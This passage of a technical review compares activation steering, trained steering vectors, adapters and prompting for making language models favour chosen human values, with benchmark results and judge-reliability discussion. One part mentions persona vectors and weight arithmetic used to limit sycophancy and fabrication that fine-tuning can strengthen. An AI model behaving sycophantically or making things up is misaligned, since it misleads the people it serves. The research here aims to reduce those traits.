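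The effect depended heavily on the direction removed. In Astra's own trials, removing the loop component from every column in the two layers raised accuracy on training problems from about 9% to 33%, while removing a random direction raised it to only 12.5%. Wang and colleagues kept Astra's direction, trained the part that sets the strength of the push, and improved the result further. *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes other edits of this form to the same model, including one that reads a single neuron in layer 23 and pushes along a fixed direction.

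Wang and colleagues also report that Astra's invented texts gave a substantially better direction than Qwen's real output. The advantage was smaller in Barry's experiment, which used an optimisation program to choose the columns and amounts. There, Astra's direction scored 51.7% on MATH-500, compared with 47.8% for a direction from the model's own text, but Astra's direction scored slightly lower on a test of instruction-following.

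In Syed's own experiment, fine-tuning in effect learned a steering vector. Syed used ordinary gradient training on only the few weights with the largest gradients, and the changes were concentrated in weights whose inputs barely vary from token to token. Changing such a weight has the effect of adding a nearly constant vector, and Qwen3.5-0.8B has no bias terms that could add one directly. Syed then trained only the weights attached to four of these inputs, and separately added three fixed vectors to the unedited model to imitate the result. On 96 problems, the model scored 42.7% with the trained weights, 45.8% with the vectors and 11.5% unedited. It finished its reasoning somewhat less often with the vectors than with the trained weights.

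The constant and input-dependent pushes also worked better together than alone. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, Astra's edit scored 52.1% and a larger edit of Syed's, applied at half strength, scored 46.7%. The two combined scored 62.2%. Syed's edit makes the model stop sooner, while Astra's lets it reason for longer before it answers.

All of these edits stop an unwanted behavior, and none concerns human values. Astra couldn't meaningfully improve Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely loops, at mathematics. This is consistent with doubts that steering can teach a model new skills, and it suggests that storing the steering in the weights doesn't remove that limitation.

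### Vectors trained on preference pairs

Averaging over contrast pairs gives a direction that separates two kinds of text, but nothing in the procedure checks that adding it changes the model's answers. Bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO), which Cao and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains the vector for that purpose. It uses the same data as DPO but keeps the model's weights frozen and adjusts only v. As Bounhar, Elbadry and colleagues (2026) describe it in *YaPO*, the method amounts to minimising

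$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BiPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(d\,\beta\,[\,g_{dv}(y_w) - g_{dv}(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

where d is +1 or −1 at random and g(y) is the logarithm of the factor by which adding dv changes the probability of answer y. With d = 1, this is DPO's loss, with the steered model in place of the trained one and the unsteered model as the reference. With d = −1, the software subtracts the vector and the loss favours the rejected answer instead.

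If adding v doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss for d = 1 is −log 0.8 ≈ 0.22 when β = 1. The loss for d = −1 is also 0.22 if subtracting v has the opposite effect, but 0.69 if subtracting it has no effect. Training therefore favors a vector that works in both directions, so the same vector can make security more or less prominent.

After training, a developer can multiply v by any steering strength, whereas DPO's weights have no such built-in setting. But BiPO trains the vector only at strengths of 1 and −1, so its effect isn't guaranteed to change smoothly between or beyond them. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. This vector isn't typical, because Hewitt built it to show that increasing the strength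 can change what a vector does as well as how strongly it does it.

Wu and colleagues' reference-free preference steering (RePS), from 2025, keeps the two directions but leaves the unsteered model's probabilities out of the loss, much as SimPO does for DPO. Xu and colleagues trained matrices, LoRA adapters and vectors using RePS, plain SFT and their own objective, SPLIT. SPLIT rewards a gap between the two answers but also keeps both probable to protect fluency. The table shows results on AxBench, a steering benchmark, using a 0-to-2 score that combines expression of the target concept, instruction-following and fluency.

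| Training method | Gemma: matrix | Gemma: LoRA | Gemma: vector | Qwen: matrix | Qwen: LoRA | Qwen: vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1.45 | 1.52 | 1.45 | 1.13 | 1.32 | 1.58 |
| RePS | 1.64 | 1.65 | 1.56 | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.64 |
| SPLIT | 1.62 | 1.64 | 1.65 | 1.43 | 1.64 | 1.65 |
| None (mean difference) | – | – | 1.06 | – | – | 1.00 |

Training the vector mattered more than the choice between editing weights and editing activations. Trained vectors scored about as well as trained weights on Gemma and better on Qwen, while the untrained mean-difference vector scored far lower. On a two-way test of psychopathic tendencies, the mean-difference vector moved Gemma only from 50% to 53%, while trained vectors reached at least 97%. So when fine-tuning beats an untrained vector, part of its advantage may come from the training objective rather than from access to the weights.

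YaPO instead trains the vector in the feature space of a sparse autoencoder, which converts an activation into a much longer list of features, most of them zero, and uses a decoder to turn the list back into an activation. Each feature tends to have a narrower meaning than a single coordinate of the activation. YaPO adds its learned vector to this list, sets negative entries to zero and decodes the result. It then adds back the part of the original activation that the autoencoder failed to reproduce, so that the steering doesn't introduce that error. Bounhar and colleagues call the method reference-free, although its loss, like BiPO's, divides by the unsteered model's probabilities.

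YaPO was tested on Gemma-2-2B with questions about everyday norms in 15 cultures, some of which share a language. YaPO's training loss fell below 0.1 within 150 steps, while BiPO's was still above 0.3 after 600. On the Portuguese questions, which covered Brazil, Mozambique and Portugal, average accuracy was 24.1% without steering, 28.9% with BiPO, 41.0% with a plain mean difference and 41.7% with YaPO.

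YaPO clearly beat BiPO there but hardly improved on a vector that needed no training, and BiPO did much worse than that vector. Xu and colleagues found the reverse. BiPO's high loss suggests that it wasn't fully trained, which would explain some of the gap. On Arabic questions that named the country or region, BiPO beat the mean difference in three of four cases, and YaPO was best or tied for best in all four. Training a vector can therefore help a lot, but it also adds settings that can be chosen badly.

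### Fine-tunes with an adjustable strength

Fine-tuning can also let developers adjust a model's balance of values after training. In Rewarded Soups, which Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2023, developers train separate copies of one starting model, each on a different reward, and then average the copies' weights. A developer with one copy trained for security and another for self-direction could mix them in a ratio of 0.7 to 0.3 and change the ratio later without more training.

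Averaging weights approximates a mixture that would be exact if it used probabilities instead. Suppose each copy has reached the optimum of its own penalised objective, so that its probabilities are those of the starting model multiplied by exp(r/β). Raising each copy's multiplier to the power of its share and combining them gives

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}\prod_k\left(\frac{\pi_k}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{s_k} \propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{\sum_k s_k r_k/\beta}$$

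which is the optimum for the weighted sum of the rewards. But a network's outputs aren't a linear function of its weights, so the averaged model can miss this target. Kunda and colleagues, who combine LoRA adapters in the same way, train extra correction matrices to bring the merged model closer to it.

*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* applies the idea of a contrast pair to whole training runs. The method uses two small fine-tunes, one for a behaviour and one for its opposite, and subtracts one set of weight changes from the other. The result is a direction in weight space that a developer can add to a model's weights or subtract from them. In one application, the method made a model less sycophantic.

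*DIAL* (2026) starts from the same kind of amplified prompting as SDA, with levels that can weaken an instruction as well as strengthen it. Level 1 is the ordinary prompt, and level 2 corresponds to m = 1 in SDA's formula. In the earlier example, where the instruction raised the probability of "stay" from 0.20 to 0.40, a level of 0.5 gives 0.29. Calculating these probabilities directly requires running the model twice for every token, so DIAL trains a steering adapter to reproduce them in a single run. Training uses levels sampled between 0.5 and 2 and keeps the language model frozen.

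DIAL's adapter takes the instruction and the recent text as input and sets a direction and a threshold for each token. If the activation falls short of the threshold, the adapter moves it just far enough along the direction to reach it, as ConVA does. But DIAL learns how the threshold should depend on the requested level, and one adapter works for any written instruction. On Gemma-2-9B, the adapter has 20.6 million parameters, far more than a value vector. DIAL's scores for expressing concepts such as "Shakespeare" and personas such as "Be humorous" rose steadily with the requested level. An instruction to favour security would fit the same format, though it is harder to grade how well a response favours security than how Shakespearean it is.

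### Steering during training

Steering can also be applied during training. In 2025 Chen and colleagues used contrasting prompts to build "persona vectors" for traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Fine-tuning on flawed data can unintentionally strengthen these traits, and the model's activations then shift along the corresponding vectors.

Chen and colleagues limit how much of an unwanted trait a model learns by adding that trait's vector during training. Suppose the training data would normally shift the activations by 3 units towards sycophancy. If the vector supplies 2 of those units, the model needs to learn only the remaining 1. Removing the vector after training then leaves a shift of 1 instead of 3. They found that this limited the unwanted change and preserved general ability better than steering against the trait after training.

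The resulting model needs no steering at inference. A developer training a model for self-direction could in principle use the same method to keep it from also becoming reckless, but the method works only against side effects that someone has anticipated and built a vector for.

### What still differs

A vector and the equivalent bias produce identical text, but they differ in who can adjust them. If the vector stays separate, whoever runs the model can change its strength, and a company could give users a slider for it. Once a developer folds the vector into the weights, changing it requires permission to edit the model. Rewarded Soups and scaled LoRA adapters have a similarly adjustable strength, as does any method that stores its change separately. These methods can adjust only the values someone has prepared for, and adding a new value still requires new contrast pairs, preference data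 or a training run. DIAL comes closest to avoiding this preparation because its target is a written instruction.

The methods also differ in when they can be changed. Software can alter a steering vector between tokens, or switch it off when a question is unrelated to the target value. A developer can swap an unmerged adapter between requests, but merged weights apply to every request until someone replaces them.

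The remaining difference is how much the change can depend on the text. Someone might want security to come first in financial advice and self-direction to come first in career advice. A fixed security vector adds the same change in both conversations, and although later layers may respond differently, nobody has trained them to make that distinction. A gate could distinguish the two topics, and an adapter or a fine-tuned model could learn to. If a value should count for more everywhere, a well-trained vector may be enough.

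## How well each method hits a requested value

Few studies test steering and fine-tuning on the same human values and the same questions. Poole and Jahanbakhsh did so for personal advice, and Mittal and colleagues for workplace conduct. In both studies, the highest-scoring method included a values prompt.

### Matching a person's profile

Poole and Jahanbakhsh needed questions on which people with different values would want different advice. They took 132 pairs of Schwartz values from different higher-order groups and had a language model write roughly a dozen dilemmas for each pair, with a short answer for each side. Other models then checked that both sides were defensible, and 1,501 dilemmas passed.

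Most of the dilemmas supplied training data, about 137 contrast pairs per value. The value vectors came from the short answers. The LoRA adapters were trained with DPO on longer versions written by GPT-4o, because training on the short ones made the model's advice too brief. The final test used 132 other dilemmas and 152 real profiles, chosen from the 959 to be as varied as possible, so each personalised method produced 20,064 answers.

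Every value-targeted method received the same two targets, the values with the highest product of relevance and personal score. Relevance is 1 for a value central to the dilemma, 0.5 for one that is partly relevant and 0 for one that is irrelevant. Suppose someone scores +1.3 on security, +0.5 on achievement and −1.2 on self-direction, and a dilemma is mainly about achievement and self-direction but touches on security. The products are 0.65 for security, 0.5 for achievement and −1.2 for self-direction, so security and achievement become the targets. A value the person scores highly can therefore outrank one that is more central to the dilemma. The researchers used only two targets because adding more vectors diluted the effect of each and risked making the text less coherent.

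Unlike the vectors, the values prompt also included up to two relevant values that the person cares little about, such as self-direction in this example, and an instruction to give them lower priority.

To score an answer, GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly it expressed each value, from 1 to 6. The researchers then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between these ratings and the person's own scores, using only the values relevant to the dilemma. Without ties, this is

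$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where n is the number of relevant values and d_i is the difference between value i's two ranks. If four values are relevant and the answer swaps the person's first and second, ρ is 0.8. If it reverses the whole order, ρ is −1. Targeting only two values doesn't limit the score much. With five relevant values, an answer that expressed the person's top two equally strongly and the other three equally weakly would still score 0.87.

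GPT-4o separately rated each answer's logic from 1 to 5, with instructions to assess whether the reasons supported the recommendation and to ignore which side the answer took.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, match with profile | Llama-3.1-8B, logic | Qwen3-8B, match with profile | Qwen3-8B, logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.131 | 4.00 | 0.096 | 4.07 |
| Prompt with demographics | 0.133 | 3.95 | 0.083 | 4.01 |
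| Prompt with full profile | 0.292 | 3.64 | 0.399 | 2.90 |
| Activation steering | 0.336 | 3.46 | 0.343 | 3.24 |
| Targeted prompt | 0.372 | 3.81 | 0.541 | 3.49 |
| LoRA-DPO | 0.377 | 3.70 | 0.249 | 3.98 |
| Steering and targeted prompt | 0.478 | 3.16 | 0.543 | 2.74 |
| LoRA-DPO and targeted prompt | 0.522 | 3.41 | 0.593 | 3.30 |

On Llama, the targeted prompt and LoRA-DPO nearly tied, and steering alone was about 0.04 behind. The prompt's small lead over steering may come from its extra instruction about low-priority values. When Poole and Jahanbakhsh removed that instruction, in a test with half as many answers, the prompt's correlation fell from 0.363 to 0.295, which is below steering's 0.336 and about the same as the full-profile prompt's 0.292. Shortening the list of values therefore seems to help little unless the prompt also names the low-priority ones, although Poole and Jahanbakhsh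 credit the targeted prompt's success to its focus on a few relevant values.

Adding the prompt to either of the other methods worked better than any method alone. On Llama, steering alone raised the correlation by 0.21 over the unsteered model, the prompt alone by 0.24, and the two together by 0.35. Steering therefore added 0.11 to the prompt's gain, so it did not merely duplicate the prompt's effect.

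On Qwen3-8B, steering added little to the prompt. The prompt alone reached 0.541 and the combination reached 0.543, while the logic score fell from 3.49 to 2.74. LoRA-DPO alone did worse than steering alone, but adding it to the prompt improved the result by 0.05. The researchers hadn't tuned the steering as carefully for Qwen. They also suggest that Qwen follows explicit instructions so well that the other methods have less to add. If so, the benefit of steering could shrink as models improve. But a larger model isn't always easier to prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a commercial model on which they could test only prompts, reached 0.354 with the targeted prompt.

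Answers that matched the requested value better usually scored lower for logic, and steering combined with the prompt scored lowest. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the judge partly penalised the values themselves. Under the prompt alone, advice aimed at personal goals such as achievement scored 3.68 for logic, while advice aimed at social goals such as tolerance scored 3.86. When 52 people rated some of the same answers, they gave LoRA-DPO with the prompt 3.88, compared with the judge's 3.41.

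That check didn't include any steered answers, and some of the faults in those answers look real. In the case of the residency about street vendors, the answer produced by steering and prompting warned that "staying with the residency" might mean missing the chance to create something important, but then advised the person to accept the residency.

### Why power and achievement are harder

The methods did worst for people whose top value was in the self-enhancement group, which contains achievement and power. The 19-value list splits power into dominance over people and control of resources. On Qwen3-8B, steering alone reached a correlation of 0.17 for people who ranked dominance first and 0.49 for those who ranked tolerance first.

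Poole and Jahanbakhsh conjecture that models are prosocial and cautious by default, so steering towards power works against that default. The unsteered results partly support this. The correlation between Qwen's unsteered advice and people's priorities was −0.04 for those who put dominance first and 0.13 for those who put tolerance first. But it was only 0.01 for those who put personal security first, whose priorities a cautious model's advice should have matched well. The default therefore looks more prosocial than cautious.

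Some of the final gap therefore comes from different starting points. With LoRA-DPO and the prompt, the correlation rose by 0.56 for the dominance group and 0.51 for the tolerance group, though dominance still ended lower. The correlation for achievement rose less, by 0.39. Steering alone raised the correlations less evenly, by 0.21 for dominance and 0.36 for tolerance. ConVA also succeeded less often on power than on most other values, so the difficulty isn't limited to this set of dilemmas.

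### Complying with every relevant value

A company may want its assistant to follow several values at once. Mittal and colleagues tested this with 800 workplace scenarios, each labelled with the organisational values it involves, about four out of 21. An answer passes only if a judge model, Qwen2.5-32B, rates it as complying with every value labelled for that scenario. The unsteered models complied with about 87% of the individual values but passed only 61% to 64% of the scenarios.

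The VIAS method uses the value-isolating pairs described earlier, in which one prompt lists all of a scenario's values and the other leaves one out.

The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which each model complied with every relevant value.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60.8 | 63.9 | 61.6 |
| Values prompt | 67.4 | 72.1 | 60.5 |
| SFT | 63.8 | 62.0 | 63.5 |
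| VIAS | 62.4 | 66.1 | 66.2 |
| VIAS and values prompt | 69.6 | 75.2 | 72.6 |

VIAS with a prompt did best on all three models, but its lead over the prompt alone was statistically significant only on Phi. On Qwen, adding the vector to the prompt fixed 77 scenarios and broke 59 others. Phi was also the only model on which the prompt alone lowered compliance, and it remains unclear why Phi gained so much from steering.

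These results came from a single vector used in every scenario, although each pair isolates one value. Mittal and colleagues made the vector by averaging the differences from all the pairs. They also tried combining only the vectors for the values relevant to each scenario. Without a prompt, that version scored 60.2% on Qwen, 65.9% on Mistral and 61.6% on Phi, lower than the shared vector on every model. It also weighted the vectors differently, so selecting the relevant values may not fully explain the lower scores. Compared with a shared vector that used the same weighting, selecting the relevant values raised the score on Mistral but lowered it on Qwen and Phi.

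This may be because the better answer in every pair came from the longer list of values. Averaging over all 21 values could cancel what is specific to each one and leave a general push towards addressing everything on the list. That would also explain why the vector works best with a prompt that supplies such a list.

The published examples fit this explanation. In one, an employee complains that older managers are holding the company back because they struggle with new technology. With the prompt alone, Qwen suggested training and mentoring, and the judge found that the response hadn't addressed innovation. With steering added, Qwen recommended a similar plan but described the joint search for solutions as a source of innovative ideas, and the response passed. When the prompt alone failed, VIAS recovered innovation more often than any other value. This thoroughness is useful to a company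 with a long code of conduct, but it doesn't show that a vector can put one chosen value ahead of another.

The SFT result is also weak evidence about fine-tuning. Mittal and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter for each model on about 1,750 to 2,110 of that model's own compliant answers, so the training mostly taught the model to repeat what it could already do. The gain over a matched baseline was statistically significant only on Phi. Even so, SFT on Qwen corrected 36% of the individual values that the baseline had missed, while steering without a prompt corrected 21% to 24%.

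The researchers didn't test SFT with a values prompt, although adding a prompt to a trained adapter gave the best result in the study of personal profiles. The scores for VIAS with a prompt are also the highest from a search over steering strengths, whereas they chose SFT's settings on 200 separate scenarios. As with ConVA's comparison, the table covers only one SFT recipe, so it doesn't show how well SFT can perform.

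### AxBench and the replies to it

An older benchmark gave prompting a larger lead. In January 2025, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, tested how well different methods could make instruction-tuned Gemma-2 models include 500 concepts in their answers, with the Golden Gate Bridge as an example. The overall score is the harmonic mean of GPT-4o-mini's 0-to-2 ratings for the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency,

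$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/f}$$

where c, r and f are the three ratings, and S is 0 if any of them is 0. An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. A fluent and relevant answer that omits the concept scores 0, and so does gibberish about bridges.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (trained low-rank edit to activations) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| SFT of all weights | 0.68 | – |
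| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained vector) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Averaged over both models, prompting came first with 0.894 and LoReFT second with 0.741. Wu and colleagues count LoReFT as fine-tuning, but it leaves the model's weights frozen and learns an edit to its activations, so it could equally count as trained steering. Prompting and LoReFT were level on the smaller model, so prompting's lead came from the larger one. The SFT score covers only 20 of the 500 concepts because training all the weights took a lot of compute.

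The mean-difference vector was at a disadvantage because it captured differences in author and subject as well as the concept. GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts that contained the concept, while the Gemma model being steered wrote the ones that didn't, in response to different instructions. Matched pairs like those in ConVA and VIAS avoid much of this problem.

AxBench's concepts are also very different from human values. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) points out that they come from sparse autoencoder features, which are often very specific and aren't organised by subject. It also objects that the test prompts aren't designed around the concepts. A model can mention a bridge by adding a sentence to almost any answer, but it may have to change its recommendation to put security ahead of self-direction.

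Sparse autoencoder features had done badly as steering vectors, with an average score of 0.165. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) nearly tripled that score by selecting features for their effect on the model's output. In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen published *Steering LLMs?*, which they call a partial rebuttal. They checked how closely each feature's activity matched the tags users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They kept the 50 best-matching features for each site and chose a separate steering strength for each one. On several sites' topics, steering Gemma-2-9B with these features worked about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, but prompting still worked better.

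This result is less helpful to someone who wants a particular value. Jørgensen and Hansen selected features that already matched a label well, then tested whether those features could steer. A user who asks for more security has to steer toward security, even if the model has a cleaner feature for a different value. The new labels were also simpler than AxBench's, and prompting scores rose when the researchers used them.

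A more direct challenge to AxBench's ranking comes from Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*. They ran a model on the same answer with and without a steering prompt and subtracted the activations, which showed what the prompt had changed at each token. It had a strong effect on some tokens and almost none on others, whereas a fixed vector pushes equally on all of them. They therefore trained a push that varies from token to token:

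$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\max(0,\; w \cdot h + b)\; z$$

Here z is the steering direction, α is the overall strength, and w and b determine how hard to push at each token. Suppose w·h + b is 3 at a word where the advice takes a side and −1 at a comma. With α = 1, the word gets a push of 3z and the comma gets none. One way to train the method is to minimise the difference between the resulting activations and those the prompt produced. The researchers could also train only on prompted answers that were coherent and hit the target.

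The method did better than existing activation steering methods and compared favourably with prompting on AxBench. This result and the success of trained vectors, such as those from RePS, suggest that AxBench's ranking reflected the vectors available in early 2025 more than a fixed limit on steering. A version for Schwartz values would still need prompts that reliably produce the desired value, because the training data come from prompted answers.

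### How far to trust the scores

Language models produced almost all of these scores, so the comparisons depend on whether they can recognise a value in a piece of advice. Poole and Jahanbakhsh compared GPT-4o-mini's ratings with those of their 51 human raters and found a correlation of 0.48 over 3,060 pairs of ratings. A linear prediction from the model's ratings would therefore account for about 23% of the variation in people's ratings. People also disagree about which values a text expresses, which limits how high the correlation could be.

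Random rating errors largely cancel over 20,000 answers, so an unreliable rater can still compare methods, but a consistent bias would remain. GPT-4o wrote the longer answers used to train the adapters, and GPT-4o-mini rated the adapters' output. The experiment doesn't rule out that GPT-4o-mini recognises values more easily in the style of its own model family, which would favour LoRA-DPO over steering.

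The effect of a values prompt also seems small in human ratings, which rose by only 0.19 points for the target values. The effect looks much larger when measured by rank correlation, which the same kind of prompt raised from 0.131 to 0.372 on Llama.

Both results can be true because rank correlation depends only on the order of the values. If an answer expresses self-direction slightly more than security, a slight push can reverse their order and change the score as much as a complete change of emphasis would. Poole and Jahanbakhsh also report the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which depends on how far the emphasis in the answer is from the profile and is zero when they match exactly. The targeted prompt reduced it from 0.176 to 0.141, and LoRA-DPO with the prompt reduced it to 0.126, so most of the mismatch remained.

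This human study of value expression tested only prompting. The researchers left out the adapters so that people wouldn't react to changes in style, and they didn't test steering either. So nobody has shown that readers notice the additional gains from steering or LoRA-DPO, which account for the two best results on Llama.

The workplace study has similar problems. Two people labelled 248 pairs of an answer and a value, and they agreed on 77% of them. But about 80% of the labels were "complies", so two people labelling at random in those proportions would agree roughly 68% of the time. Cohen's κ, which corrects for this and runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.25. The judge agreed with each person more than they agreed with each other, with a κ of 0.40 for one and 0.43 for the other.

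Mittal and colleagues also rescored some of the same answers with a second judge, Mistral-Small-24B. It passed only 44% to 47% of the unsteered answers, compared with 61% to 64% for the first judge. The main comparisons still pointed in the same direction and remained statistically significant, so the ranking of those methods is more trustworthy than the percentages. But the two judges agreed with each other more than either agreed with the human raters, which suggests that they may make some of the same mistakes.

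Ratings of logic are even less reliable. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's judge agreed with their human raters at a κ of 0.21, and pairs of human raters agreed with each other at only 0.10. A difference of a few tenths in the logic scores is therefore not enough to choose between two methods. Jørgensen and Hansen found that AxBench's judge sometimes gave a concept score of 0 to text that matched the requested topic. Their trial with Danish students found no clear bias towards any steering method, but it was too small to rule one out.

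### Steering on top of preference training

All the models in these three comparisons were instruction-tuned, and such models have usually had preference training too. Steering was mostly compared with small adapters trained on little data. Poole and Jahanbakhsh trained each adapter on roughly 137 pairs, and Wu and colleagues used 72 positive examples per concept. None of the three studies trained a reward model and ran full RLHF towards the requested values, so they can't show whether steering could replace the training that made the model an assistant.

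Jørgensen and Hansen point out that a prompt is hard to beat because the model has learned to follow instructions. When a targeted prompt matches an adapter, its success therefore also depends on a great deal of fine-tuning done before the experiment.

To test whether value steering can replace RLHF, researchers would take two copies of a base model. They would apply only value steering to one and put the other through full RLHF with annotators who favoured the requested value. No published study appears to have made this comparison. Hu and colleagues started with base models but guided them with a second network trained on reward scores.

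The closest study of activations is older. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Preferences through Representation Engineering*, compared their method, RAHF, with DPO and with RLHF using PPO. In one version, they fine-tune one copy of a model on preferred answers and another on rejected answers. They then run both copies on the same text and subtract their activations, which gives a difference vector, v. Finally, they train a LoRA adapter to make the original model's activations match

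$$h_{\text{target}} = h_{\text{original}} + \alpha v$$

RAHF reportedly did better than RLHF and the other methods in both human and automated evaluations. It learns its direction by fine-tuning on preference data and stores the result in an adapter. Its success therefore suggests that activation differences are a good training target for general answer quality. It doesn't show that steering an untuned model at inference can match RLHF or make the model favour one value on request.

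*Steerable by Design* (2026) comes closer to testing steering on an untuned model. It steers Pythia-2.8B, which has no official instruction-tuned version, after supervised fine-tuning. It tests steering toward concepts like those in AxBench, not choices between human values.

A base model could be easier to steer than an instruction-tuned one. Abootorabi and colleagues found that value vectors reflect Schwartz's circle less well in instruction-tuned models than in base models, which suggests that post-training disturbs some of the structure that steering relies on. If models' prosocial defaults come from post-training, a base model should also be easier to steer toward power and achievement. But a base model may not answer the question at all, so the steering would have to make it behave like an adviser as well as change its values.

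## Steering several values at once

People usually want to steer a model toward a set of priorities rather than a single value, so a steering method has to strengthen some values and leave others alone. The simplest approach is to add one vector for each value. But vectors for different values usually overlap, so adding one has some of the effect of adding the others.

### Why a push towards one value moves others

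The overlap between two vectors of length 1 is their inner product, which equals their cosine similarity. If the vectors for security and conformity have an overlap of 0.7, adding the security vector moves the activation by 1 along security and by 0.7 along conformity. Doubling the strength doubles both movements, so it doesn't make the steering more selective.

The solution is to subtract some of the conformity vector at the same time. If the push is a times the security vector plus b times the conformity vector, moving security by 1 and conformity by 0 requires

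$$a + 0.7b = 1, \qquad 0.7a + b = 0$$

The solution is a ≈ 1.96 and b ≈ −1.37. The combined push is 1.4 times as long as the original because most of the security vector's length pointed in a direction that the two values share. If the push has to keep its original length so that the text stays coherent, security moves by only 0.71. The combined push gets longer as the overlap increases, reaching twice the original length at an overlap of 0.87 and more than three times at 0.95.

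With more values, the same calculation uses a matrix G that contains the overlap of every pair. If w lists how much of each value the user wants, the coefficients are

$$c = G^{-1}w$$

This correction comes from *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, published in September 2026. It needs no training. A developer can protect a value by including its vector and requesting zero change, but values left out are not protected. The cancellation is exact only for the activations at the steered layer, and later layers can still turn the steering into an unwanted change in the answer.

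Mittal and colleagues dealt with overlap earlier in the process, by writing contrast pairs that isolate one value.

### Testing the correction

The experiments used climate questions from Stack Exchange and four relevant values: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and concern for future generations. To build each vector, the researchers ran the model with a persona that stresses the value and with a neutral prompt, then averaged the difference in activations. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the overlaps between vectors ranged from 0.54 to 0.87. Over 70% of the variation among the four vectors lay along a single shared direction, which the researchers interpret as a general tendency to be opinionated.

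A judge model compared each steered answer with the unsteered one and picked the one that emphasized a given value more. A tie counted as half a win, so a win rate of 50% means no change. The net steering effect is the win rate for the target value minus the average win rate for the other three. The table gives it in percentage points.

| Model | Vector added directly | Overlap corrected |
|---|---|---|
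| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 5.9 | 14.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2.5 | 7.2 |

The correction helped on all three models, but the result on the 8B model is small (1.2 and 4.0 in the paper's more detailed table for that model). It also helped with longer lists of values. With eight values on the 3B model, plain addition had a net effect of −3.5, meaning the other values gained more than the target, while the corrected version reached 9.0.

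In one example, a tenant asked how to get a landlord to install better insulation, and the researchers steered the model towards accuracy. Without the correction, the model talked about cost savings and property value. With it, the model suggested inspecting the attic and walls, photographing the problems and measuring the insulation's thermal resistance.

On the 3B model, the correction raised the target's win rate only from 55.2% to 56.8%. Most of the gain in the net effect came from the other values, whose average win rate fell from 49.4% to 42.9%. But 49.4% is already almost no change, so by this measure the uncorrected vectors hardly leaked on average. The correction mostly pushed the other values below their usual level. This raises the net effect, even though a request of zero is supposed to leave a value where it was.

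The results differed when human annotators judged 240 of the comparisons. For target values, they picked the steered answer 33% of the time with the correction and 15% without it. For the other values, the rates were 14% and 12%. By their judgments, the correction strengthened the target values and made little difference to how often the other values gained.

Part of the improvement may also come from pushing harder, since the correction lengthens the push and the paper leaves unclear whether the researchers shortened it again. In the paper's own test on 20 questions, plain addition's net effect rose from −0.6 at a strength of 15 to 11.7 at 45, even though the paper argues that stronger steering can't help because it increases the target effect and leakage in proportion. Stronger steering can't explain all of the improvement, because the corrected version did better than plain addition at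 each of the five strengths tested, reaching 32.7 at the highest.

Another way to avoid overlap is to use vectors from classifiers, which were nearly perpendicular (overlaps of 0.21 or less). They had a net effect of 5.8 on the 3B model, about the same as the uncorrected persona vectors, but only 0.1 on the 8B model. The researchers conclude that the directions that detect a value aren't the ones that steer it. This may not apply to ConVA, because its classifiers learned whether a text supports or opposes a value, while these learned only whether a question involves one.

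### Prompts, and requests for two values

Instructing the model to emphasise the target value had a net effect of 16.9 on the same 200 questions, compared with 14.0 for corrected steering, but the difference could be due to chance. Combining the two worked better than either alone. On 100 of the questions, the instruction scored 17.1, corrected steering 12.9, and the instruction with steering at half strength 27.7. At that strength, the combined answers were about as fluent as those from steering alone. With steering at full strength, the combination reached 37.3, but the text became noticeably less natural as measured by perplexity.

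A better prompt might have closed much of that gap. The researchers tried three wordings on 50 questions, and the net effect ranged from 12.6 for the plain instruction to 29.2 for a persona, such as an environmental justice advocate. Corrected steering scored 15.3 on those questions. They combined steering only with the plain instruction, so it isn't clear how much steering would add to a persona prompt. The vectors came from persona prompts, and for a single value it may be simpler to use the persona prompt directly.

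The case for vectors is stronger, in principle, when a user wants values mixed in specific proportions. Besides the single-value requests described so far, the researchers tested five requests for two or three values in equal amounts, with 100 questions for each. The average net effect was −2.6 for plain addition, 1.9 for the corrected version and 6.2 for a prompt that named the values. The difference between the two steering methods wasn't statistically significant. The researchers didn't test unequal proportions such as 0.7 and 0.3, even though the paper presents control over such ratios as an advantage of steering.

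The correction worked best when the requested values overlapped least. For accuracy and social justice, which have an overlap of 0.54, it raised the net effect from −5.0 to 5.5. In a separate test with social justice and future generations, which have an overlap of 0.87, plain addition scored 15.5 and the corrected version scored 3.5.

The paper attributes such failures to the large coefficients needed to separate nearly parallel vectors. But steering toward two similar values equally doesn't require separating them. In the example with security and conformity, a coefficient of 0.29 on each vector would move both values by 0.5. The large coefficients come from the values the user didn't request. A request for equal parts of technology and future generations, which also did badly, gives social justice a coefficient of about −2.1, calculated from the published overlaps. Social justice overlaps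 strongly with both requested values but has a target of zero, so the correction steers strongly against a value closely related to the ones the user wanted.

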